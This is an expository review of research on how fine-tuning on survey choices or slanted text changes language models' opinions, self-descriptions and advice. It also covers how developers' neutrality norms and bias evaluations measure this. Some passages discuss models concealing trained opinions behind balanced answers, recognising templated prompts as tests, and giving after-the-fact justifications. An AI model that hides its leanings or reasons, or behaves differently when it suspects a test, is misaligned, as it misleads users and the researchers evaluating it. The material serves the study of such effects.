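Training on the choices may have made matching reports more likely as a side effect, and Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect to find their weights. A side effect would still count as transfer, because training on the letters A and B changed a different kind of output. But that output was five numbers with no prose, and the preferences belonged to characters such as Macbeth, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would recommend condos with low ceilings to a user.

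The prompt in this experiment also named the five features, so the models only had to supply the numbers. Naming a trained preference without such help can be much harder. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of dishes for which the model left out all five ingredients rose from 4 to about 90 per cent. Yet when Agarwal asked which of a traditional chef's ingredients it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. A second training method, which rewarded the model for leaving the ingredients out, reduced this to 0.07.

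The model still had some access to the information. Its answers about which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes with 87.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.4 per cent for always guessing each ingredient's usual status. Training had suppressed the names of the ingredients, even in answers about other cooks, and a model can't list what it avoids without naming it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, got better descriptions by adding a separately trained component that makes a fine-tuned model describe its hidden behaviour. The component detected the behaviour in all seven of their test cases. A model's failure to describe a preference when asked is therefore weak evidence that the preference is absent.

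### Sports teams and political ratings

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, used even simpler training data. Every example paired the question "What's your favorite sports team?" with just a team name, such as "Clemson football". Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 99 answers naming teams from the American South and another on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

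An earlier experiment that Terry cites gave some reason to expect this. Researchers trained a model to answer with 19th-century names for birds, and it began to act as though it were from the 19th century in general. So a list of names can teach a model something broad if the names have an obvious common source.

Terry asked each model nine questions, chosen in advance, about subjects such as abortion, immigration and the two main American parties. The models had to answer with a single digit from 0 to 9, and Terry recorded the probabilities of the five most likely answers. The untuned model gave one digit a probability above 95 per cent on eight of the nine questions. The fine-tuned models spread their probability over more digits, and on some questions the centre of the spread moved by several points.

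The ratings did not move along party lines. Both fine-tuned models supported the constitutional right to bear arms more strongly than the untuned model did, but they also supported abortion. Both often gave a 0 for support of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, which the untuned model rated 5. They occasionally gave gay marriage a 1, although the untuned model almost always gave it a 9.

The two models' ratings were similar on most questions, so the shift in them probably came from something the two sets of training data shared. Both sets taught the model to state a favourite without hesitation, and Terry suggests that this may have weakened its neutrality norm. Both also repeated one question with about a hundred different answers, which may have made the model less coherent in general. Training a third copy on neutral one-line answers, such as the capitals of countries, would help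 separate these explanations.

This is quite different from the risk experiment, where the models' self-descriptions matched the direction of the training. It also differs from the experiments of Dierking and colleagues, in which copies trained towards opposite poles wrote answers that were far apart. If a model has acquired a disposition, such as a general preference for risk, its answers to differently worded questions should be consistent. But ratings can become more spread out without any such preference. Once training has made the choice of digit less certain, some sampled ratings will be extreme, and a 1 for gay marriage may be just an unlikely digit that happened to be sampled.

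### Asking for the reason

To find out whether there was anything behind the unusual ratings, Terry followed each model's rating in the conversation with a request to elaborate on its choice of number. Terry collected 50 explanations for each selected rating and had the untuned model sort them into five categories.

| Category | What the explanation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Defends the rating | Gay marriage, 1: the number showed a lack of support |
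| Contradiction | Supports a very different rating | Gay marriage, 1: "Marriage equality is a basic human right" |
| Reversal | Withdraws the rating | Gay marriage, 1: "My response should have been a 9" |
| Non-answer | Mentions the subject but doesn't explain the number | Democratic Party, 0: "Pragmatic Republicans" |
| Incoherent | Makes no sense | Abortion, 9: "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection" |

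The first four examples come from the southern model. The coastal model's explanations were more often incoherent, and even its coherent ones justified the rating less often.

The same test would be useful after any training on survey answers. If a model rates education spending the top priority, a researcher can ask why and check whether the reason supports the rating. If its explanations consistently support the trained answer, the model can at least put that position into words. A mix of supporting, contradictory and nonsensical explanations suggests that training changed the rating without giving the model a stable view.

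The categories need care, though, because the justification in the table restates the rating without giving a reason for it. A stricter judge would count a reason only if it could persuade somebody who didn't already share the opinion, such as a claim about a policy's effects.

A bad explanation doesn't always mean that the rating is meaningless. Terry also asked about ordinary ratings, such as a 9 for gay marriage, and the fine-tuned models' explanations fell into roughly the same mix of categories. The untuned model almost always justified its ratings, usually after a reminder that it was an AI without personal opinions. Fine-tuning had therefore made the models worse at explaining ratings in general, so their explanations alone can't show which ratings reflected a view.

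Terry's method may also have encouraged reversals, because Terry prefilled the chosen ratings, inserting them into the conversation as though the model had just produced them. In Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.1 called an out-of-place word, "bread", a mistake when Lindsey had prefilled it as the model's answer. It accepted the word as intentional when Lindsey had also added a pattern associated with bread to its earlier internal activity. Qwen may not work the same way, but a model that gives a 9 in most draws could be right to call a prefilled 1 a mistake. It would be safer to draw the ratings normally, follow up on those that appear and report how often each one appears.

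A good explanation can also mislead, because models readily defend an answer with reasons they didn't use to reach it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) classified 3,578 explanations that models gave after changing their answers. The most common kind was an argument about the content, made up after the fact. Some explanations appealed to other people's opinions when the prompt hadn't mentioned anyone.

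The reasons a model gives can also depend on its instructions. In *Follow the Norm* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned to break norms gave self-interested reasons 85 per cent of the time. When a system prompt stressed honesty and fairness, the same model gave only reasons that supported the norms.

In a stronger version of the test, the researcher would therefore ask the model about the subject again in a new conversation, without showing it its rating. The judge would rate the stance of this second answer without seeing the first, and the researcher would compare the two. If a model rates gay marriage 1 and argues against it in both conversations, its position doesn't depend on having a rating to defend. If it argues against gay marriage only when it can see the 1, the rating is probably causing the argument.

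### From self-description to decisions and advice

A model's description of itself may not match the essays it writes or the advice it gives. A model that calls itself a risk-taker could still tell a retired couple to keep their savings in the bank.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a model's description of its risk-taking and its actual risk-taking can change separately. They added vectors to the internal activity of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The models then answered personality questionnaires and played two games. In one they could turn over more cards, and in the other they could pump up a balloon further, for a larger reward at a greater risk of loss.

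The team compared each effect with the typical variation among random vectors and counted it only if it was at least 3.5 times as large. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 cases but never changed the model's play. Vectors built from the model's own choices in a game had a median effect of 42 times the typical variation on play and 1.8 times on questionnaire answers.

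This seems to conflict with the findings of Wang, Engels and colleagues, whose vectors came from training on choices and did change the models' self-descriptions. One possible reason is that their training covered many kinds of scenario that had only risk in common, while each of Kocielnik and colleagues' choice vectors came from a single game and kept only 7 per cent of its effect in the other game. Similarly, survey questions on many subjects may be more likely to teach a model a general position than many questions on one subject. But Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors changed the models' internal activity only temporarily, so the results don't show what fine-tuning on the same games would do.

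Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested trained risk preferences in decisions without a list of options. The goal was a moderately cautious model that would, for instance, take a certain $40 over a coin flip for $100 but prefer a 75 per cent chance of $600 to a certain $5. The researchers trained some models on lists of gambles using three methods, including imitation of 1,000 worked answers and comparisons between 600 pairs of answers. They then had the models divide a budget with no options listed.

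The models trained on lists often answered in the template they had learned and put the whole budget into the gamble, the opposite of what the training was meant to teach. Other tests placed the decision inside a larger task, had the model act through a software tool, or replaced the numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". Across the four changed formats, the Qwen models trained on lists made the intended choice 46 to 57 per cent of the time. The best Qwen models trained on open-ended situations to match a written description of a cautious character did so 90 and 95 per cent of the time. With Gemma models, however, the list-trained versions did as well or better.

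The same training on options can therefore carry over in one model family and largely fail to in another. The worked answers contained more than a bare choice, but including the working did not guarantee that the preference survived when the options were removed. It may even have given the models a more rigid template to repeat.

Dividing a budget is closer to advice than answering "risk" or "safety", but the model is still making the decision itself. The effect can weaken when the decision is a user's. Dhoot and colleagues found that, in the Gemma models trained on the written character, caution about the model's own money carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to a user's money. A direct test of advice would be to ask models trained on risky choices and models trained on safe ones how the retired couple should invest, without mentioning gambles or the models' own preferences,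 and compare how much each recommends putting into shares.

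## Opinions withheld from direct questions but visible in advice

Developers train assistants to stay balanced on contested questions, which could keep a changed opinion out of essays and direct replies. This training restricts advice less, because assistants often make a recommendation when a user asks which job to take.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from an assistant

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by giving relevant context "without taking a stance". The exception is fundamental human rights violations such as slavery, which the assistant should clearly call wrong. When several views are reasonable, the assistant should present the strongest arguments for each and give each view space according to how widely people accept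 it and how good the evidence for it is.

This balance is only a default. If a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the assistant should write it. A developer can have the assistant reply as an opponent of affirmative action. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction should override the default, so the assistant shouldn't drift towards a view because of the mood of a conversation. OpenAI also regards refusing to discuss a controversial subject as steering the user, not as staying neutral.

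In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, and OpenAI recommends that it flip an imaginary coin and answer "YES". A survey researcher who forced this assistant to choose would record an opinion that OpenAI did not intend it to have.

OpenAI's examples of how an assistant should give advice vary. When a user asks whether to break up with someone, the assistant should help the user think without answering yes or no. When another asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme, the recommended reply declines to give direct financial advice but adds that broad index funds serve most people better than individual stocks. An assistant can therefore follow the guidance and still lean towards one course of action.

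Anthropic aims to give Claude "political even-handedness", which Fortune (2025) describes as treating competing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that match a list of character traits. According to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*, one trait is answering in a way that would not let anyone identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

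### How the companies score balance

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes the position that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. To test this, OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts with varying political slants on 100 topics. A language model graded the replies for five faults, which Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* lists as dismissing the user's view, escalating it, expressing personal political opinions, covering the sides unequally and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3. The Decoder reports that the remaining bias appeared mainly on emotionally charged prompts, and strongly liberal prompts produced more of it than strongly conservative ones.

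Anthropic gives a model pairs of prompts on the same subject from opposite political sides and checks whether it treats them differently. The test has 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. The test also measures how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89 per cent and Llama 4 scored 66 per cent.

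In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts and sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but failed to engage with the request. An overall score also doesn't show which side got the better replies, so a researcher looking for a trained stance would need to record this for each pair.

These documents describe what the companies want, and the models don't always comply. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec. A grader rated each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72 per cent of the prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89 per cent. The prompts cover 225 requirements, with fewer than three prompts for each on average, so the overall rates are weak evidence about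 neutrality in particular.

### A hidden opinion or no opinion

According to the masking hypothesis, survey training changes which side a model favours, but the model still writes balanced text out of habit. Alternatively, the model may have learned only which answer letter to pick, without acquiring a general opinion. Jo's results fit both explanations.

The difference becomes clearer if we separate how often a model takes a side from which side it takes. Let *s* be the share of essays that take a side, and *f* the share of those essays that take the trained side. The share of all essays that take the trained side is then *s* × *f*. The table shows invented results for 100 essays.

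| Model | *s* | *f* | Trained side | Opposite side | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before opinion training | 10% | 50% | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Hidden opinion | 10% | 90% | 9 | 1 | 90 |
| More willing to take sides | 80% | 50% | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Both changes | 80% | 90% | 72 | 8 | 20 |

A model that had learned only a letter shortcut would match the top row. A model with a hidden opinion is hard to distinguish from it, because the number of essays on the trained side rises only from 5 to 9, a difference of about 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Yet when the model with the hidden opinion takes a side, it now chooses the trained one nine times out of ten. To find a hidden opinion, researchers need requests that make the model take a side, or a measurement that works even when it doesn't.

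### Tests that get around the neutrality norm

Since assistants will generally argue for a position on request, a researcher can ask for an essay on each side and compare the quality. Suppose a judge gives the untuned model 6.0 out of 7 for its essays in favour of education spending and 6.2 for its essays against. After training in favour of spending, the scores are 6.1 and 5.6, so the gap has moved from −0.2 to +0.5, a shift of 0.7 towards the trained side. The judge needs to rate the reasoning and evidence separately from how firmly the essay takes the side. A model could favour one side and still argue well for the other, so equal quality is only weak evidence against a hidden opinion.

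Comparing the probabilities of matched texts avoids sampling altogether. The researcher prepares a paragraph for each side, as similar as possible in length, tone and vocabulary, and computes:

Shift = ln(*P*₁(for)/*P*₁(against)) − ln(*P*₀(for)/*P*₀(against))

*P*₁ is the trained model's probability for a paragraph after a given prompt, and *P*₀ is the untuned model's. If the two paragraphs were equally likely before training and the favourable one is nine times as likely as the other afterwards, the shift is ln 9, or about 2.2. This could happen even if a balanced reply remained far more likely than either. Subtracting the untuned model's log ratio removes the effect of wording differences that influence both models equally. If training also made the model prefer one paragraph's style, that preference would still affect the result, so the test needs many pairs by different writers.

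The researcher could also get around the norm by using a persona, because OpenAI doesn't want the assistant to impose an objective point of view on role-play. The researcher could ask, without mentioning politics, for a letter to a newspaper from a 50-year-old plumber, and see whether the plumber's opinions shift after training. But if the model was trained to predict survey answers, as Suh and colleagues' models were, a shift may only mean that its estimate of what plumbers think has changed.

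The researcher can also set a task that the assistant can't complete by presenting both sides, such as choosing one of two applicants or drawing up a budget. Ordering it to pick a side in a debate is less useful, since it may choose at random. A budget gives more information than a yes or no, although the assistant can still split the money equally unless the task makes that clearly impractical.

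The requests should also sound natural. Chalkidis asked people and language models to rank prompts by how likely a real person was to type them. People ranked real prompts first 14.5 percentage points more often than prompts built from templates. Language models ranked prompts written by another model first 29.5 points more often than the templates. If models recognise templates this easily, they may respond to them as tests, though Chalkidis didn't examine whether that changes the replies.

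If the matched texts and recommendations shifted towards the trained side while replies to direct questions stayed the same, that would be good evidence of masking. If no test showed a shift, and the samples were large enough to detect a modest one, the letter shortcut would be the better explanation. Jo's two political prompts asked directly for the model's thoughts, and an assistant has most reason to stay balanced when asked that way.

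### Training that mainly teaches a model to take sides

Opinion training may instead weaken the neutrality norm. A training set of survey answers contains thousands of examples in which the right response to a contested question is to pick an option, and few or none in which it is to present both sides. The model could learn to state opinions more often without changing which opinions it states.

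Training that makes a model take sides more often can look like a change of opinion if the model already leaned one way. Suppose an untuned model takes a side in 10 of 100 essays, 8 of them liberal and 2 conservative. After training, it takes a side in 80 essays in the same proportion, 64 liberal and 16 conservative. The gap grows from 6 essays to 48, and a researcher who looked only at the average stance would report a large move to the left. Terry suspected that training on favourite sports teams had similarly weakened the norm against taking sides.

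Training copies of a model on opposite sides helps test whether its opinions changed or it only became more willing to state them, because greater willingness alone would make both copies write similar essays. The copies trained by Dierking and colleagues did not write similar essays. OpenAI's grading categories would also help, because a rise in personal political opinions without a lasting tilt towards the trained side would suggest that the model had mainly become more outspoken.

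### Survey answers rewritten as advice

*PLURAL* is the most direct attempt so far to train survey values into advice. The researchers started from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries, and kept the 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave or what they should pursue. A language model turned each respondent's background, questions and answers into a request for advice with two replies, a preferred one that agreed with the respondent's answers and another that opposed them. A further prompt expanded both replies into the kind of response an assistant would write.

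In one example, based on a survey answer from a Brazilian woman in her fifties, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against joining and suggests reporting the danger through official channels, while the rejected reply argues for striking. The survey answer determines only which reply is preferred, so the model trains on several paragraphs of argument and never on a bare choice.

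The team told the generating model to take sides in both replies and not to sound neutral. DPO trains a model by comparing the two replies, so when both take a side, it mostly teaches the model which side to take. Imitating the preferred replies would also teach it to be one-sided.

The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of five countries, on about 17,000 to 19,000 pairs per country. They tested the copies on 900 written dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of cultural values among some 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE uses its own nine dimensions, including assertiveness and planning for the future, so the models couldn't do well by repeating the survey's categories. GPT-5 Mini scored each answer from 1 to 7. For each dimension, the researchers took the absolute difference between the model's average score and the country's, then averaged the nine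 differences.

*PLURAL* reports these errors for India:

| Training | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| 5,000 pairs from Indian personas, without survey answers | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| 5,000 pairs from Indian survey answers | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All the Indian survey pairs | 0.943 | −27.7% |

Both sets of 5,000 pairs came from the same writing process, so the survey answers themselves seem to account for much of the improvement. The error fell in all five countries, by 15.7 per cent (Japan) to 27.7 per cent (India). Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced it by only 1.4 to 6.3 per cent. People in three of the countries also compared replies from the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which. The estimated chance that they would call the trained model's reply more typical of their country was 72 per cent in India, 71 per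 cent in Japan and 58 per cent in Brazil, though the figure for Brazil was not statistically distinguishable from an even split. The researchers picked the 36 dilemmas where the two models' scores differed most, so the difference in ordinary replies is probably smaller.

But the five trained models were very similar. On average, two countries' real profiles were 0.494 points apart on each dimension, while two models trained for different countries were 0.089 apart, or 18 per cent as far. India's error fell by 0.361 points, so the Indian model's scores moved by at least that much on average, and most of the movement was probably common to all five models. Perhaps training made their decisions less extreme, which would bring them closer to almost any country's average. Because of a related concern, the team repeated the experiment on two Qwen models using Brazil, whose profile is further from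 the global average than India's. Their errors fell by 6.7 and 6.0 per cent, much less than Llama's. Models trained to imitate the preferred replies for two passes through the data, instead of with DPO, kept 30 per cent of the difference between countries.

The test also bypasses the neutrality norm. Its system prompt requires the model to give a decision with a short explanation, and at least some of the dilemmas spell out both choices. In one, a senior job opens up at the model's supposed workplace, and the model has to say whether it would compete with its coworkers or hold back to protect those relationships. In the earlier table's terms, the prompt pushes *s* close to 100 per cent and the scores measure something like *f*. Even then, scores on some subjects, such as gender equality, changed little on average. The researchers think this may be because matching some countries' views on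 gender equality would conflict with the model's existing safety training.

*PLURAL* therefore shows that values from a survey, once another model has turned them into advice, can affect written decisions on a different set of dilemmas. It doesn't test whether training on the original options would have had the same effect, or whether the trained values would appear if a user didn't ask for a decision.

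### A career decision with the opinion left out

In a hypothetical case, a firm in another city offers a bookkeeper a better-paid job, but her parents, whose shop she works in, want her to stay. She asks an assistant for help thinking it over. One model has learned to favour personal choice and another loyalty to the group, but neither mentions these values in its reply.

Chalkidis had a model write slanted requests and told it to convey the slant in four ways that don't depend on loaded words. Advice can be slanted in the same four ways. The examples here are invented.

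| How the slant appears | Favouring personal choice | Favouring loyalty to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Something taken for granted | Suggests how to tell her parents she is leaving | Suggests how to decline the offer politely |
| Starting point | Her career is hers to shape | The shop is a shared family project |
| What comes first | Pay, training and independence | Her parents' age and workload |
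| Whom to consult | A careers adviser | An older relative |

Both replies could be accurate, mention the other side and end by telling her "only you can decide." OpenAI's recommended reply about the break-up opens with nearly the same words. Even this statement is not quite neutral, because it assumes that the choice belongs to her alone, which her parents may dispute. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that the idea of neutrality itself puts some values, such as tolerance, ahead of others.

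A political-bias score would probably miss this lean, because nothing in the conversation is about politics. Direct questions might miss it too. Kour and colleagues gave ten models survey questions with fixed options and found that they consistently took strong positions on subjects such as women's rights and the environment but neutral ones on individualism. They argue that hidden leanings can affect a model's recommendations, though their survey doesn't measure advice.

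A single reply can't show which way a model leans, since there are good reasons for either choice. A researcher could collect many replies from each model, have a judge rate which choice they favour, and then reverse the wishes, so that the parents want the bookkeeper to take the job and she wants to stay. A model that favours personal choice should then lean towards staying, while one that favours ambition or higher pay should recommend the new job both times. Comparing the two versions therefore helps to identify the value behind the advice.

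Researchers could measure the strength of the lean by varying the salary. Suppose the untuned model recommends the move in half of its replies when the new job pays 30 per cent more, and the model trained towards personal choice reaches the same rate when the job pays only 10 per cent more. The training has then changed the advice as much as raising the offer by 20 per cent of the bookkeeper's current salary would, and she could not see this from the one reply she reads.

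## Training on written ideology and its spread to survey answers

Researchers also test whether training on written text changes a model's survey answers. They train the model on written answers with a political slant and then record which options it picks on a questionnaire.

### From one political subject to another

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, showed that a slant learned on one subject can spread to others. They had GPT-4 use Pew survey questions to write about 6,000 new ones on six subjects, including race, immigration and science, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question. They then trained Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on up to about 1,000 answers from one side on one subject, after removing questions that touched on the other five.

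GPT-4 labelled the models' written answers as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. Before GPT-3.5 was trained, GPT-4 labelled 57 per cent of its answers about science as left-leaning and 5 per cent as right-leaning. After GPT-3.5 was trained on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-4 labelled 6 per cent of its science answers as left-leaning and 40 per cent as right-leaning.

The training answers did not have to be obviously partisan. GPT-4 labelled only 43 per cent of the supposedly right-leaning answers about gender and sexuality as right-leaning, and 49 per cent as neutral. Training GPT-3.5 on these answers still raised its share of right-leaning answers about the economy from 9 to 84 per cent. About 1,000 slanted answers had a substantial effect on Llama-2-7B, even when the team mixed them with 52,000 general instructions and replies.

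Chen and colleagues also gave the trained models the Political Compass Test. Left-leaning training moved the models towards the libertarian left, and right-leaning training moved them towards the authoritarian right, whichever subject the training covered.

However, many training questions kept their answer options, and some answers picked one, such as "Definitely yes", before giving reasons, so the training data were not purely free-form. The prompt for the written test also told the models to state a clear position, which overrides the neutrality norm.

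### Two hundred answers about economics

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Robert Graham, Edward Stevinson and Yariv Barsheshat used training data that had no answer options and was much less obviously political. They had Claude Opus 4 write right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 technical economics questions. For example, the right-leaning answer on the best tax base stressed the economic cost of taxing capital and recommended low rates, while the left-leaning answer favoured taxing capital gains and wealth transfers.

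All the answers were in dry academic prose. Claude was instructed to avoid political parties, politicians, culture-war topics and moralistic language. The team checked that the answers stayed on economics and were factually defensible, and every set passed OpenAI's moderation check. GPT-4.1 was trained only on the questions and answers, with no description of the slant.

The team trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of 200 answers, with four passes through the set. The balanced copy is a control that shows what happens after training on academic economics without a deliberate slant.

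For the written test, each copy answered every prompt five times, on subjects such as criminal justice, health and cultural taste. Another GPT-4.1 model rated the political lean of each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 100 (strongly left-leaning), and the team divided the ratings by 100. The judge looked for implicit signs of a lean, such as whether an answer emphasised individual responsibility or collective solutions. The measure of change is:

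Shift = average rating after training − average rating before training

A negative shift is therefore a move to the right.

### How far the writing moved

On subjects outside economics, the right-leaning copy shifted by an average of −0.186 and the left-leaning one by +0.168. The table compares the datasets using the paper's averages over ten broad categories, which are slightly larger.

| Training answers | Right-leaning | Left-leaning | Balanced |
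|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic prose | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Same claims in an assistant's tone | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| Practical business and finance | −0.13 | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| Musical taste | −0.22 | +0.15 | |
| Think-tank publications | −0.07 | +0.11 | |
| Academic economics, mixed 1:1 with general requests | −0.02 | +0.10 | |

The untuned model averaged about 0.58, so the two academic economics copies ended up near 0.38 and 0.78. That gap of 0.40 is not much smaller than the gap of about 0.50 on new economics questions. The slant also appeared on everyday subjects such as consumer preferences, where the shifts were −0.18 and +0.16. Answers to control questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, shifted little (−0.02 and +0.05).

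Scores from judge models in three other model families showed the same pattern across subjects but differed on whether the left or right shift was larger. The shifts were −0.14 and +0.24 with GPT-4o as the judge, and −0.21 and +0.15 with Claude Sonnet 5. The direction of the shifts is therefore much more certain than any difference in size between left and right.

The music data had no policy content. In one set of 100 short answers, the speaker preferred country music, and in the other, pop, indie and hip-hop. The think-tank data came from published explainers, so the effect isn't limited to text written by another model. But the explainers covered openly political subjects, including gun policy and immigration. Another copy of the model, trained on 50 human-resources answers that emphasized diversity and inclusion, moved left by 0.152.

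In a version of the experiment outside politics, a copy of the model trained on pseudoscientific food-safety answers became more credulous about subjects such as weather and history. A second copy, trained on accurate answers in the style of a wellness magazine, also became more credulous, but to a lesser extent. The second copy also pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions, as did a copy trained on sales advice for food supplements.

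To test whether examples in a prompt would have the same effect as fine-tuning, the researchers gave the untuned model five of the training answers and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. On economics, this reproduced most of the shift in both directions. On the ten other categories, the average shift was about +0.15 with left-leaning examples but only −0.01 with right-leaning ones. Much of the rightward spread therefore appeared only after fine-tuning.

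Mixing in an equal number of everyday and coding requests halved the leftward shift and nearly removed the rightward one. The leftward shift remained significant in all ten categories. Graham and colleagues suggest that the rightward shift shrank more because the training was working against GPT-4.1's existing left lean.

In the repeat on Gemma-3 12B, the shifts in writing were smaller, at −0.04 and +0.09. The balanced copy moved by −0.06, further right than the copy trained on right-leaning answers. The right-leaning slant therefore had no apparent effect on Gemma's writing beyond that of training on economics.

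The right-leaning copies sometimes endorsed racial pseudoscience in response to leading prompts, and the left-leaning copy sometimes defended political violence. On 85 prompts designed to draw out far-right views, average extremity on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.14 to 0.40 after right-leaning economics training. It also rose to 0.29 after balanced training, so the right-leaning slant can't account for the whole increase.

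### The same models on forced choices

The researchers then tested the trained copies on four sets of forced-choice questions. They wrote the first set themselves, turning 159 of the open questions from the written test into choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. Six models from different companies labelled the options without seeing the intended labels, and their labels matched the intended ones 92 per cent of the time.

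The second set, OpinionQA, has 1,506 questions. For each one, the team used a rescaled Wasserstein distance to compare the model's probabilities for the answer letters with the answers of Democrats and Republicans. The score is the average distance from Republicans minus the average distance from Democrats, so a positive score means the model is closer to Democrats.

The third was the Political Compass Test, which gives an economic and a social score, each from −10 to +10. Negative scores are left on the economic scale and libertarian on the social one. The last was the 2021 edition of Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a government agency's online tool that compares a voter's answers to 38 policy statements with the parties' positions. The models answered it in German.

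| Training answers | Left-leaning choices | OpinionQA | Compass, economic | Compass, social | Closest German party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | +0.047 | −8.38 | −8.10 | Greens |
| Right-leaning economics | 42% | +0.008 | −4.00 | −6.62 | Greens |
| Right-leaning, assistant's tone | 33% | −0.002 | +1.38 | −5.95 | Free Democrats |
| Balanced economics | 59% | +0.034 | −3.50 | −5.74 | Greens |
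| Left-leaning economics | 86% | +0.072 | −10.00 | −9.49 | The Left |
| Left-leaning, assistant's tone | 83% | +0.073 | −8.75 | −8.15 | The Left |
| Right-leaning music | | −0.058 | +3.38 | +6.10 | AfD |
| Left-leaning music | | +0.076 | −9.63 | −8.82 | The Left |

In every pair, the copy trained on right-leaning answers scored to the right of its left-leaning counterpart on all these tests. The effect extended to German politics, although none of the economics instructions concerned German parties. After right-leaning academic training, the model was still closest to the Greens, but its agreement with the pro-market Free Democrats rose from 49 to 63 per cent. After training on right-leaning answers about music, the model was closest to the AfD, the rightmost party in the German parliament.

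The assistant's tone weakened the rightward shift in writing, from −0.20 to −0.13, but strengthened it on all the forced-choice tests. One possible reason is that the conversational training left more of the neutrality norm in place, a norm that matters less when the model must pick an option. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

The order of the options also affected the answers. The right-leaning academic copy chose the left-leaning answer 62 per cent of the time when it came first and 23 per cent when it came second. Reversing the order changed the copy's majority choice on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 18 per cent for the untuned model. At first, the team always listed the right-leaning answer first, which exaggerated this copy's shift. The percentages in the table average both orders.

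Some of the spread may come from shallow associations between words. The researchers also asked about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork or stir clockwise or anticlockwise. The untuned model chose the options associated with "right" 47 per cent of the time. This rose to 54 per cent after training on right-leaning academic text and fell to 42 per cent after training on left-leaning text. Choices between east and west did not change. Training on politically slanted text can therefore teach a model associations that aren't views about policy.

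### A small survey shift or a different scale

The OpinionQA changes look much smaller than the changes in writing, but the two scores have different ranges. The two academic economics copies are 0.40 apart in writing and 0.064 apart on OpinionQA.

Let *W*(*M*, *D*) be the model's average distance from Democrats, *W*(*M*, *R*) its distance from Republicans, and *W*(*D*, *R*) the distance between the two parties. The score is then:

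*W*(*M*, *R*) − *W*(*M*, *D*) ≤ *W*(*D*, *R*)

The limit follows because the model's distance from Republicans can't exceed its distance from Democrats plus the distance between the parties. The same argument applies in the other direction, so the score lies between −*W*(*D*, *R*) and +*W*(*D*, *R*). Even a model that answered exactly like Democrats would score only as high as the average disagreement between the parties.

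The paper doesn't report that disagreement. If it were 0.15, the full range would be 0.30, and the gap of 0.064 would be 21 per cent of that range. The left-leaning music copy scored +0.076, so the range is at least 0.152, and the gap is at most 42 per cent of it.

The average also includes many questions on which the slant made almost no difference. On trust in science, the left-leaning economics copy scored 0.00 and the right-leaning copy −0.01. On the 2020 survey about guns, they scored +0.21 and −0.03. A small average can therefore include large shifts on a few divisive subjects.

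Part of the rightward change on OpinionQA may have happened because the model became less confident. After training on right-leaning academic text, its answers were closer to Republicans' answers but no further from Democrats'. If training made the model spread its probability over more options, its answers could move closer to those of a divided public without favouring the Republican answer. Jo found that lower confidence alone produced much of the improvement after survey training.

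The Political Compass test can instead make a small change look large. The team scored only the most probable answer to each proposition, so if the probability of "agree" fell from 51 to 49 per cent, the recorded position could reverse.

The 159 matched questions give the best comparison because their subjects come from the written test. On these questions, the economics copies' choices differed by 44 percentage points, which is about the same share of the scale as the 0.40 gap in writing. A share of choices isn't the same as a judge's rating, but this result gives no reason to think that the slant mostly disappears when the model has to pick an option. The OpinionQA figures are small at least partly because of the scale.

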